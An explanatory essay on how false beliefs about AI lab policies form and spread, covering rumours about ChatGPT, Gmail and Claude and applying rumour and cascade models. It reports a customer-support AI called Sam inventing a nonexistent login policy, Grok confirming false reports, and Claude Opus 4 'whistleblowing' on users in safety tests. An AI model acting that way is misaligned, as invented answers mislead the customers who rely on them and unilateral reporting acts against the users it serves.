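# How public misperceptions of AI lab policies form and shape regulatory pressure

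## What lab policies, misperceptions and regulatory pressure are

In November 2025, several news outlets reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, would no longer give legal or financial advice, but it continued to draft contracts on request. The same month, viral posts warned Gmail users that Google had signed them up to have their private messages used to train its AI models. The security firm Malwarebytes repeated the warning, then withdrew it. A forged screenshot seemed to show Anthropic banning a user of its chatbot, Claude, and reporting that person to the authorities.

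An AI lab is a company that develops advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. A lab policy is a rule or commitment that a lab has published or follows in practice. A misperception is a belief about such a policy that the best available evidence contradicts. Misperceptions don't always harm the lab. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) surveyed 224 people about using ChatGPT at work and found that 90% wrongly believed their personal information would be anonymised. Among those whose employers had rules for such tools, the most commonly reported rule was to anonymise data before typing it in.

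People who hold false beliefs about a lab may trust it too little or too much, and may ask governments to act or see no need for them to. Measuring how often this happens requires a clear idea of what lab policies are and when a belief about one is false.

### Where labs write their policies down

Lab policies appear in four main kinds of document, and the labs write all four themselves.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a lab's models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits using the company's services for weapons development, fraud or academic dishonesty, among many other things, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose access. The rules bind customers, while OpenAI keeps the right to withhold access and to grant exceptions to chosen partners. The rules also do not describe how the model will behave. A ban on using ChatGPT for certain kinds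 of advice is not an instruction to ChatGPT to refuse, and much confusion starts when people read it as one.

OpenAI's changelog for this policy has fourteen dated entries since February 2021, ten from the first two years and four since. The entries are brief, and a reader who relies on them can miss a change of wording. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. The current version instead bars "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), a short summary for users, lists four changes. It does not name this one, though "requirements for high-stakes uses" may cover it.

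Privacy terms govern what the company itself may do with its users' data. Labs revise them far more often. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected archived privacy policies from AI companies in five countries for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. They counted 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025 and 13 of Anthropic's between February 2023 and May 2025, or about one every two to three months for each company. Many revisions coincide with a product launch, and some follow action by a regulator. One month after Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI added an explanation of its legal grounds for processing data, along with notices on model training. Tao and colleagues treat these matches in timing as correlations, not proof of cause.

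An AI company's main privacy policy seldom gives all the relevant details. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 documents to establish how six American companies treat users' chats. For OpenAI alone, they needed the main policy, an addendum and four FAQ pages. Unsurprisingly, users in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) described policy changes as frequent and often confusing, especially when they affected default settings.

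Privacy terms bind the company, at least in principle. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can require businesses to disclose their data practices and follow the practices they disclose. But King and colleagues add that by 2025 the agency had taken no action against a large developer of language models over privacy.

Labs publish a system card, which some call a model card, when they release a new model. It describes the tests the lab ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Because it covers one model at one time, it soon goes out of date. A safety framework is a lab's standing plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its models.

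Safety frameworks and system cards were voluntary until California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the act, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Developers must also publish a transparency report before they release a model, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) interprets the act as accepting a system card that contains the required information. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework. Brookings, a think tank, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

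For the biggest companies, the safety framework has changed from a pledge to a duty that the state can enforce. But SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, so it doesn't cover what a lab tells the public about chat data, medical advice or banned accounts, the subjects of the rumours above.

### Five ways a claim can be wrong

False claims about these documents differ in how they relate to the truth, and the difference decides what evidence can refute them.

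1. An invented claim matches nothing the lab has written or done. The forged notice to a Claude user is an example.
2. An exaggerated claim stretches a real rule. In February 2026 users took a change in Anthropic's documentation as a ban on using its Agent SDK, a kit for building AI agents, with a Max subscription; as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, the company meant only that people building a business on the kit should pay through its developer interface.
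3. An outdated claim was once correct. Until September 2025 Anthropic trained its models on consumers' Claude chats only if they opted in; it now does so unless they opt out.
4. A misattributed claim reports something real but gives it the wrong date or setting. The ChatGPT reports presented an old restriction as a new one, and other reports have presented Claude's attempts to alert the authorities during Anthropic's safety tests as a feature of the product.
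5. A contested claim concerns something that the company's terms permit and the company says it doesn't do. The Gmail warning belongs here.

An outdated claim is the easiest of these to make in good faith, because the person repeating it may have read the policy carefully a year ago. It can also make the lab's policy look better than it is. Someone who still believes Anthropic's old rule, for example, thinks their chats are safer from training than they are.

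The categories overlap somewhat. The ChatGPT reports were mostly misattributed, but they were also partly exaggerated and partly true. KnowTechie, a technology site, quoted the earlier rule, which warned against "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" without a qualified person involved. The October text dropped the mention of financial advice, added a test of whether advice requires a licence, and appeared in a single list for all of OpenAI's products instead of several. The trade publication PPC Land therefore overstated the similarity when it called the restrictions in a March 2025 copy "identical".

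### Testing a claim

Calling something a misperception takes three comparisons: with the policy's text, with observed behaviour, and with what the text would allow.

Checking a claim about a lab's policy requires the version in force on the date of the claim, which often means finding an archived copy. This comparison alone is enough to identify most outdated claims and old rules that people report as new.

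Behaviour is harder to check, because only some of it is visible. Anyone can ask ChatGPT for a draft contract and see whether it writes one, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that it still did. But people outside Google can't check what data the company used to train its AI model, Gemini. Evidence about a company's data practices is usually limited to its own statements, disclosures by former employees or in court filings, and the findings of regulators with the power to investigate.

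The third comparison is a check on the first two. A policy may not mention a practice, or may be worded broadly enough to cover it, and in either case a claim that the company *could* do something may be right even if the claim that it *does* is unproven. The same comparison applies to beliefs that flatter the lab, such as the belief that ChatGPT anonymises personal information. King and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy as saying that the company "may" aggregate or de-identify personal data. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI once removed the "may" from its European policy, which turned a possibility into a statement of fact, and later put it back. The policy allows anonymisation but doesn't promise it, so 90% of those surveyed were counting on something OpenAI had not committed to do.

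A claim about a lab's policy is a misperception if both the policy's text and the lab's visible behaviour contradict it. If the text does not rule out the alleged practice and outsiders cannot observe whether it happens, the claim is contested, and confident statements on either side go beyond the evidence.

A company's statement that a report is "misleading" does not settle whether the report is true, as the Gmail case shows. Google replied on X to what it called misleading reports, and BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* quotes the central sentence: "We do not use your Gmail content to train our Gemini AI model". This denial is fairly direct, but it covers one model, in the present tense. The news site 9to5Google also observed that the word "misleading" leaves wiggle room, since a report can mislead without containing anything false. Google's written terms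 leave more room for using personal data than the denial does. According to TechSpot, people who switch on Gmail's "smart features" agree to let Google use their information and activity to personalise the experience. King and colleagues found that Google discloses more generally that it may use data from its other services to train models or to personalise its chatbot. None of this makes true the viral claim that Google trains Gemini on Gmail content. Malwarebytes' *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025) withdrew that claim after a closer look at Google's documentation and blamed the mistake on vague wording, including its own.

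A lab can also deny something other than what people asked about. OpenAI said it had not changed how ChatGPT behaves, which fits what users could see, but it had changed the wording of its terms. The company did not reply when Bloomberg Government asked about the intent behind the new wording, which lawyers interviewed by the outlet read as a way to move liability onto users. Sometimes a denial conflicts with the company's own text. In the Agent SDK case, an Anthropic employee wrote on X that nothing was changing and called the new text a "docs clean up", and the company said it would make its documentation clearer. Until then, subscribers could not know whether Anthropic would follow the post or the less reassuring documentation.

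Vague denials are worth little, but a specific denial is decent evidence if an insider, a court or a regulator could later expose it as a lie. It is better evidence where lying would be illegal.

### Regulatory pressure and the chain from rumour to rule

Regulatory pressure is anything that makes official action against or about labs more likely. It includes public demand expressed through opinion polls and complaints, letters from legislators, inquiries by regulators, lawsuits and bills. In August 2024, for example, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' data to train Grok, the chatbot made by the lab xAI. Tao and colleagues found that xAI added a section for Europe to its privacy policy nearly three months later. Private plaintiffs can also apply pressure. Around the time of the Gmail rumour, a proposed class action in California alleged that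 Google had given Gemini access to Gmail, Chat and Meet without proper consent. The timing does not establish that the suit and the rumour were connected.

Much of the pressure on labs does not come from rumours. The California State Assembly's analysis traces SB 53 to experts' warnings about catastrophic harm and to a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier, broader bill. Anyone arguing that a false claim led to a rule has to address explanations like this one.

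The argument has seven stages. Someone makes a claim, others spread it, and some of the people who see it believe it. A correction then reaches some of the believers and changes some of their minds. The remaining belief changes how much people trust the lab, and lower trust makes them want stricter rules. Finally, officials respond to that demand. The sequence can stop at any point. For example, a claim that millions of people see may convince very few of them, and officials may never hear of a demand that pollsters can easily measure.

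A misperception that makes a lab look better than it is should reduce the demand for rules, if it has any effect. Official action can also lead to new misperceptions, because regulators prompt labs to rewrite their policies and people can misread each new version.

No study appears to have followed a claim about an AI lab's policy through all seven stages, but researchers have tested individual links. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) hypothesized that people who trust the AI industry are less willing to support either mild or strict regulation of it, because a similar pattern appears in other industries. For example, people who trust fuel companies tend to be less supportive of rules on the supply of gasoline. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested whether messages affect policy views by showing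 a representative sample of 2,142 Americans material that framed AI's effect on the environment as good or bad. The positive version lowered support for regulation. Because this was an experiment, it can provide evidence of cause. But the messages were not about lab policies, and a change in survey answers does not necessarily lead to legislation.

Testing the whole chain from misperception to regulatory pressure would require measuring the same people's beliefs before and after a rumour, tracking their trust and policy views for some months, and then looking for the claim in the official record. The last step is the hardest because officials seldom give all their reasons. The best evidence is a letter, complaint or bill analysis that repeats the claim, though officials may have used the claim to justify something they already meant to do. Without such a document, suggestive timing can only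 make a link plausible.

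## How false claims about lab policies start

A false claim about a lab's policy usually starts with an event that has a clear date, such as a changed document, a different-looking settings page or an account that stops working, which someone then explains wrongly in public. Forgers also tend to draw on recent news. Journalists and fact-checkers documented five episodes from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to trace each from its trigger to a denial or retraction. In all five, the false claim was close to something true, which made it harder to dismiss.

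### A policy is reworded

Until October 2025, OpenAI split its usage policies into universal rules, rules for building with its tools, and rules for its API, the interface through which developers run its models in their own products. A single list replaced them on 29 October. A copy of the new text printed from OpenAI's website on 3 October already contains the clause on professional advice and gives 29 October as the date the text takes effect. The clause seems to have caused no stir for most of that month.

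A rumour that ChatGPT would stop giving legal and financial advice took off on 3 November. PPC Land traces it to a report by Nexta, a Belarusian news outlet. Other outlets ran the story that afternoon without checking the policy. By the end of the day, David McSweeney, a search-engine consultant, had found similar wording in an archived copy of the policy from March and posted it. However, Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* dates the rumour on social media to late October, so Nexta may have amplified a claim that was already circulating.

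People added details as they passed the story on. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* presented the ban as fact and gave fear of lawsuits as the motive. It reproduced a viral post claiming that ChatGPT was now officially an "educational tool", and reported that the model would explain general principles and then refer users to a doctor, lawyer or financial professional. OpenAI's text contains none of this. People spreading the story turned a rule for customers into a description of the chatbot, then inferred how a chatbot under such a ban would behave.

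Kalshi, a prediction market, posted on X: "JUST IN: ChatGPT will no longer provide health or legal advice." The Verge's *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice* quotes Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, who called the claim "not true" and said that the language on legal and medical advice was "not a new change to our terms". Kalshi deleted its post.

Prediction markets can gain from dramatic posts. InGame describes a false post from January 2026 about the United States acquiring part of Greenland. Within about an hour and a half, the odds on that outcome rose from 22.7% to 27.9%. It is unknown whether any such motive lay behind the ChatGPT post.

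Setting the versions of the clause side by side shows how much of the rumour the text could support.

| Version | What customers may not do | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Before 29 October 2025 | Provide tailored legal, medical/health or financial advice | A qualified person is involved |
| From 29 October 2025 | Provide tailored advice "that requires a license", with law and medicine as the examples | A licensed professional is appropriately involved |
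| Current text, effective 20 November 2026 | Build or offer AI tools that give others such advice; suggest that the AI itself holds professional credentials | A licensed professional is appropriately involved (for the advice only; the credentials rule has no exception) |

The words "no longer" were wrong, because the restriction was old. The reports about financial advice were especially inaccurate, since finance is the one field that the October clause stopped naming. But a careful reader in October could not tell exactly whom the clause bound. McSweeney took it to mean that nobody should use ChatGPT's answers as the basis for advising a third party. Read literally, though, it also covered a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease, since she is using the service for the provision of tailored advice. The merger of the lists added to the uncertainty, because if the old rule had bound only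 developers, the new one applied to more people. OpenAI's changelog covers the whole revision in one sentence about "a universal set of policies". The current wording, which refers to "building or offering AI tools", supports the narrower reading.

In October 2025, lawyers fairly inferred that OpenAI's terms were about liability, and the law firm Baker Donelson noted that users could still ask for legal, medical or financial advice. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that the terms make it harder to sue OpenAI for malpractice, and that the company could countersue users who tried for breaking its rules. The rumour drew attention to refusals instead, but the evidence for those was thin. Some Reddit users reported them, while others got normal answers to similar questions. ChatGPT's answers vary between conversations, so a person who went looking for a refusal could find one and take it as proof.

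Several attempts to correct the rumour also got the policy wrong. Fact Crescendo rated the claim misleading, but it attributed to OpenAI's usage page a flat rule that ChatGPT "must not be used to provide medical, legal, or financial advice", which does not appear in the October text. Fact Crescendo also said that ChatGPT could not interpret symptoms and would reject questions such as whether to take ibuprofen for a rash. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* contradicted itself, reporting that the line about advice requiring a licence was in earlier versions and then that older policies had lacked the reference to licensing. On 18 December, the law firm KJK was still telling clients in *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (2025) that OpenAI "Bans Personalized Professional Advice".

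### A settings page is redesigned

On 19 November 2025, Dave Jones, a blogger and YouTuber, posted what he called an important message for everyone using Gmail. According to TechSpot, he and Malwarebytes both took the wording of Gmail's settings menu to mean that Google was training AI on users' content. Malwarebytes published its warning on the 20th, Google denied the claim on the 21st, and Malwarebytes corrected its article on the 22nd.

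Google had reworded and moved the controls for Gmail's "smart features", which include spam filtering, sorting and suggested replies, but had not launched anything that week. Users who saw the new text had no explanation for it. Many of them knew that Google was adding Gemini to its other products, and the word "smart" suggests AI.

The first version of Malwarebytes' article told readers to disable two separate settings "to fully opt out of feeding your data into AI training". Near the end, Pieter Arntz, who wrote it, noted that the settings might not yet be on in a reader's account and weren't on in his. He took this as a sign that Google was introducing the change gradually, though he would have seen the same thing if Google had changed nobody's settings. Arntz was right to check, and the result counted against his claim, but gradual rollouts are so common in software that he could attribute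 the result to one.

Other companies had made it reasonable to suspect Google of training its AI on Gmail. Tangermann notes in *Google Denies Reading Your Gmail to Train Its AI* that SoundCloud and WeTransfer had both been caught quietly changing their terms so that they could train AI on users' uploads. In *Google says Gemini isn’t trained on Gmail, pushing back on ‘misleading reports’*, 9to5Google suggested that money may also have been a motive for spreading the claim. It compared the posts to the old chain messages that asked people to share a notice to stop Facebook from doing something, and noted that X now pays for popular posts. It gave no evidence that any particular person had posted for money, and it thought most people reposted out of genuine concern.

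VICE's *Google Says Gmail Doesn’t Use Your Emails to Train Its AI* quotes the denial Google spokesperson Jenny Thomson gave The Verge. She called the reports misleading and then made three statements, each narrower than it first sounds.

- "We have not changed anyone's settings." This answers the charge that Google had just opted people in. But it would also be true if the features had been on all along. VICE reported Google's position as being that the features are off until a user enables them. The technology site Chipp.in wrote that the default depends on where the user lives: Google keeps them off in the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, yet the writer found them on in one of his accounts there.
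- "Gmail Smart Features have existed for many years." The name has, but by Chipp.in's account Google built Gemini into the features in 2025. Someone who agreed to them years ago agreed to something else.
- The last statement was the denial about training Gemini, and training is only one use. Gemini has to process a person's email in order to summarise it, so a user who objects to any AI reading her messages gets no comfort from the denial.

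Tangermann also quotes the spokesperson telling reporters that Google is "always transparent and clear" when it changes its terms and policies. Many users saw the relabelled settings page as a policy change, though Google may not consider it one.

Malwarebytes retracted the claim promptly and candidly, putting the correction at the top and rewriting much of the article. But the instructions lower down still tell readers to switch off both settings, "or AI training may continue". On 15 January 2026, nearly two months later, National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #475* (2026) repeated Jones's claim and reported that Google might use people's data for training.

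### Evidence is forged

The false claim about a Claude ban notice started with a screenshot rather than a misread document. In early 2026, a user on X posted an image that appeared to show Anthropic banning an account and reporting its owner to the authorities. Anthropic said that the message was not real and that it had not been banning legitimate accounts, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real*.

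The image was easier to believe because it appeared while Anthropic was cracking down on outside programs that used Claude without authorisation. VentureBeat described the crackdown as the end of unrestricted access to Claude, and reported that developers at the rival lab xAI had lost access to Anthropic's models at about the same time, apparently in a separate dispute. Developers were therefore expecting bans. A threat to involve the authorities was also more believable after the 2025 posts about Claude Opus 4 "whistleblowing" on users, a behaviour seen in Anthropic's own safety tests.

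Both halves of the notice also resemble things Anthropic does. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company's page of enforcement figures, lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. Users appealed 398,000 bans, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000, or roughly one appeal in ten. In the same period it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Most concerned known abuse images that software had matched automatically.

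Later in the year Anthropic did report users' conversations to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases. In August a man in a Claude chat claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company banned his account and called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and as of early September police had not arrested or charged him. About six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, according to *‘You are never truly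 anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), and prosecutors charged her with a felony. She said she had been using Claude as a diary.

These cases don't make the screenshot genuine, but they limit what anyone can conclude from the denial. A user who took that denial to mean that Anthropic never contacts the police about a chat would have been wrong by September. The two referrals don't show that Claude reports people, since employees made the decision. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat has to be. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't use the policy to judge the next screenshot of this kind and have to ask Anthropic.

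A forged statement can also make a lab look better. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published internal source code for its programming assistant, Claude Code. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, puts the leak at 500,000 lines and attributes it to a packaging error. Two days later a screenshot on X seemed to show a post on Anthropic's blog entitled "We Leaked Nothing: An Exercise in Controlled Chaos". In the post, the company supposedly admitted that the leaked code was an elaborate fake for April Fools' Day, as were nearly 3,000 internal documents exposed a few days earlier. The forger used details from coverage of the real leaks, down to an apology to the security researchers who had spent their weekend on the files.

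In *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*, a fact check for Lead Stories, Thompson could not find out who made the image. She asked Anthropic, which replied the same day that the leak was a "release packaging issue caused by human error". This is more persuasive than most company statements because Anthropic admitted a mistake when calling the leak a prank would have spared it some embarrassment. The company had also already asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove copies of the code, which it would have had little reason to do if the leak were fake.

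### An AI system invents the policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support, and an agent called Sam replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. One customer posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, and others began to cancel their subscriptions. According to a New York Times report summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, customers had been told that they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer.

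Sam was an AI system, and Cursor had no such policy. Michael Truell, co-founder of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, apologised on Reddit for what he called an incorrect response from "a front-line AI support bot". He said the company was looking into a bug that logged people out. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, judged the apology too little and too late, and compared the case to Air Canada's, whose chatbot had told customers about a refund policy that didn't exist.

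Anysphere was a start-up selling a coding tool, so this was not strictly a false claim about a lab's policy. But the same thing could happen with a lab's chatbot, because a language model asked about a rule can produce a fluent answer whether or not the rule exists, and people can ask the chatbot about the lab's own terms as easily as they could ask Sam about logins. Something similar happened during the ChatGPT rumour, when, according to McSweeney, quoted in PPC Land, xAI's chatbot Grok at first confirmed the false reports and changed its answer only after he gave it more context. Grok was repeating a mistake that journalists had made, whereas Sam's answer had no source.

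The Cursor case is also unusual because the false claim came from the company itself, in reply to customers who had sensibly asked it. A sceptic could have checked the ChatGPT rumour against OpenAI's own text, and Google's documentation was enough to change Malwarebytes' mind. Only a public statement from someone senior could correct Cursor's claim.

### Filling gaps by inference

Sam made the common mistake of assuming that when something annoying happens, there must be a rule behind it. Emily Thorson, a political scientist at Syracuse University, has studied how people form false beliefs about government in a similar way. In *The Invented State* (2024), she argues that most such beliefs form when people know part of how a policy works, try to make sense of the rest, and settle on something plausible but wrong. This can happen without anyone misleading them, and she does not attribute most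 of these beliefs to laziness, stupidity or party loyalty.

Thorson interviewed people about issues they cared about and asked them to explain the policies as they would to a child of nine or ten. She noted the false statements that kept coming up and then asked a representative sample about them. Her favourite example appears in *The impact of policy misinformation* (Grossmann, 2024), an interview with her. More than half of those surveyed thought that China held most of the United States' national debt, when the true share was around 10%. As Thorson reconstructs it, people reasoned that a household owes its debts to someone outside the household, that the country has a large debt, and that China is often in the news, so the country probably owes the money to China. Each step is sensible. Some people then concluded that China could repossess American property, which they are unlikely to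 have heard from anyone.

Thorson found a second pattern in answers about Social Security, the American state pension. The most common explanation for its financial trouble was an ageing population, which is correct. But about a third of people blamed wrongdoing, such as fraud or officials diverting the money. Thorson connects this to a well-known bias toward looking for an intention behind an event before looking for an impersonal cause.

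News coverage often doesn't fill these gaps. Thorson examined articles specifically about Medicare and immigration policy and found that fewer than half described the existing policy at all. Muttaqin (2025), in a review of her book, lists the reasons she gives for this, including that journalists prefer what is new and often forget how little readers know. He also notes her finding that people are more inclined to reason about a policy when it seems to affect them personally.

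Thorson studied government programmes, so applying her account to AI labs is an extrapolation, but the conditions look similar. Few people read a usage policy, news outlets seldom describe one that hasn't changed, and rules about private messages or medical questions feel personal. The extrapolation works best for a belief that never became a rumour. Most of the workers in the survey described earlier thought that ChatGPT anonymised their personal information. Probably nobody told them so, and they assumed that a large company would take this precaution. Thorson also doubts that people carry most facts in their heads, and suspects that they often construct an answer when a researcher asks. Some of those workers may never have thought about anonymisation before the survey.

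Thorson's account also fits the people who started the Gmail rumour. Jones and Malwarebytes had an unexplained settings page, a vague phrase and general knowledge of what technology companies do with data. From what was mostly a change of labels, they inferred that Google had deliberately opted everyone in. People who read their warnings didn't need to infer anything, because the warnings already contained the conclusion. Thorson's theory therefore explains where such a claim comes from better than why millions accept it, which depends on how it spreads.

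The ChatGPT rumour partly fits this explanation. Anyone who assumes that a company builds its rules into its product could naturally infer "the chatbot will refuse" from "you cannot use our services for". Thorson found that the press neglects existing policy, which would also explain why an old clause was reported as new. Most readers had never heard of the restriction, so they couldn't tell that it wasn't new. But the claims about an "educational tool" and its script of referrals went well beyond the policy, and journalists who could have read the document repeated them as fact.

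Cursor's customers got false information from the company's own support address, so Thorson's account doesn't describe them. It also doesn't cover the forged ban notice or the fake blog post, whose makers invented the evidence. Thorson accepts a similar limit in her own field. She thinks, for example, that politicians' rhetoric probably did much more than people's own reasoning to shape false beliefs about welfare reform in the 1990s. Gaps in knowledge still help forgers. Few Claude users could have said what a real ban notice looked like or when Anthropic would call the police.

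## How the claims spread

Only a few people wrote the first Gmail warnings in November 2025, but Google was responding to them publicly within two days. Two simple models describe how a claim can spread this fast. One tracks a rumour through a population until people tire of telling it, and the other tracks a single post through its reposts. They give different predictions about whether a claim with only a few early sharers will spread widely.

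### Running out of people to tell

In the 1960s, the mathematicians Daley and Kendall introduced a rumour model that divides a population into people who haven't heard the rumour, spreaders who are passing it on, and stiflers who know it but have stopped. People meet in pairs at random. A spreader who meets someone who hasn't heard the rumour turns that person into a spreader. A spreader who meets anyone who already knows it realises it is old news and stops, so when two spreaders meet, both stop.

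As Ducasse (2026) explains in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, this stopping rule distinguishes rumours from diseases. Sick people usually recover whether or not their neighbours are ill, but spreaders stop because other people already know the rumour. An epidemic dies out unless each case infects more than one other person on average. A Daley–Kendall rumour has no such threshold. Even if very few people start it, almost everyone they meet at first hasn't heard it, so it always reaches a sizeable part of the population.

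The rumour dies out before it reaches about 20% of people, though. Suppose a fraction x of the population has not heard it. A spreader's next meeting creates a new spreader with probability x and stops the existing one from spreading it with probability 1 − x, so the number of spreaders rises until half the population knows and then falls. Adding up the gains and losses puts the fraction spreading at 2(1 − x) + ln x, which returns to zero when x is about 0.203. The fraction peaks at x = ½, when 1 − ln 2, or about 31% of the population, is spreading the rumour at once. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, proved that the peak in a random population approaches this value as the population grows.

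The 20% figure depends on the strong assumptions that the population is closed, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and each person who hears the rumour starts repeating it at once. In the model, nobody doubts or corrects the rumour, and whether it is true makes no difference. The figure also depends on how easily people stop repeating it. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez analyse a version in which spreaders who meet an informed person stop only some of the time. If they stop half the time, the share who never hear the rumour falls to about 6%. A warning that ends "tell your friends" could plausibly have this effect, because the sender has a reason to repeat it to people who may have heard it but not acted.

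Real populations don't mix evenly either. Ducasse put the model on a network of communities and showed that a rumour moves through them like a wave. In some simulations, people also considered what distant communities knew when judging whether the story was still news. The rumour then settled in isolated "bubbles" and left other places largely untouched. People who assume the whole internet has heard a story may not bother to tell their neighbours.

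### Chains of reposts

On X and similar sites, a claim often spreads as a cascade, the chain of reposts that grows from one original post. Mathematicians describe cascades with branching models, in which each sharer leads, on average, R more people to share. The original post counts as one, its direct reposts add R, reposts of those add R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected size of the cascade is 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until it runs short of people.

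In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2021) tested a branching process model on 39,547 cascades of web links from October 2010 and 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 same-sex marriage referendum. After the first few generations, the average number of further retweets per retweet stayed roughly constant, as the model requires, at 0.90 for the links and 0.46 for the referendum. The model fit better when they assumed that people who follow many accounts are less likely to retweet any one message.

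| R | Expected cascade size | Size after cutting R by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.5 |

Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.675 shrinks the expected cascade from 10 posts to about 3, while the same proportional cut barely affects a claim that was hardly spreading. A small deterrent to sharing can therefore greatly reduce the spread of a highly contagious claim. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes on X reduced spread. Conversely, slightly more alarming wording that raises R from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected cascade.

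These are averages, but most cascades end after a repost or two and a few become enormous. Complex Stories' *Your friends are funnier than you are* points out that very large cascades are still rarer on social media than the classical model predicts for R close to 1. *Self-reinforcing cascades* (2024) proposes that this is because a claim can gain or lose strength as it passes from person to person, so weak versions die early. A repost on X copies the original exactly, so a claim's strength can change there only when people write new posts. The ChatGPT rumour fits this pattern, since OpenAI's own clause drew little notice and the "no longer" version spread widely.

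The two models make different predictions about rumours that start small because a Daley–Kendall spreader keeps telling people until they meet someone who already knows, whereas a reposter usually shares a post once. A single post therefore behaves more like a branching process, and most single posts spread very little. But people wrote the ChatGPT claim afresh on several sites and in news articles. Each new version had another chance to spread widely, so the rumour as a whole was harder to extinguish than any one of its cascades.

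### Whether falsehood spreads differently

Neither model includes whether a claim is true. The best-known evidence that truth affects how claims spread comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They took rumours that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and searched tweets from 2006 to 2017 for replies linking to those organisations' sites. They traced each reply back to the original tweet and collected its retweets, which gave them about 126,000 retweet cascades involving some 3 million people.

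The false claims spread more than the true ones on every measure. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades (chains of retweets) routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after controlling for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Bots sped up true and false claims about equally, so the difference came from people.

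"Truth" here means a claim that seemed doubtful enough for a fact-checker to investigate and then turned out to be right. Fact-checkers might also favour false claims that are already popular. To test this, Vosoughi and colleagues had students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the pattern was nearly identical. But rumour-detection software had picked those cascades, so the study still can't show how a false report about a lab's terms would spread compared with an accurate, dull one.

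Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false claims travelled through longer chains of sharing and spread more broadly than true ones. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) tested whether this was only because false cascades were larger, since large cascades tend to be deep and broad whatever they contain. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences disappeared. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) gives the example that if two stories had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by their pattern of sharing. Juul and Ugander's method can detect real differences, because videos, images, news and petitions still spread in distinct patterns after the same matching.

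In the branching model, false claims have a higher R, but the gap need not be large. An R of 0.85 gives an expected cascade size of 6.7, compared with 10 for an R of 0.9. Ugander concluded that platforms would gain little by restraining accounts with many followers or flagging long chains, since this would slow true and false stories alike. He preferred measures that make false claims less contagious, such as asking people to consider accuracy before they share.

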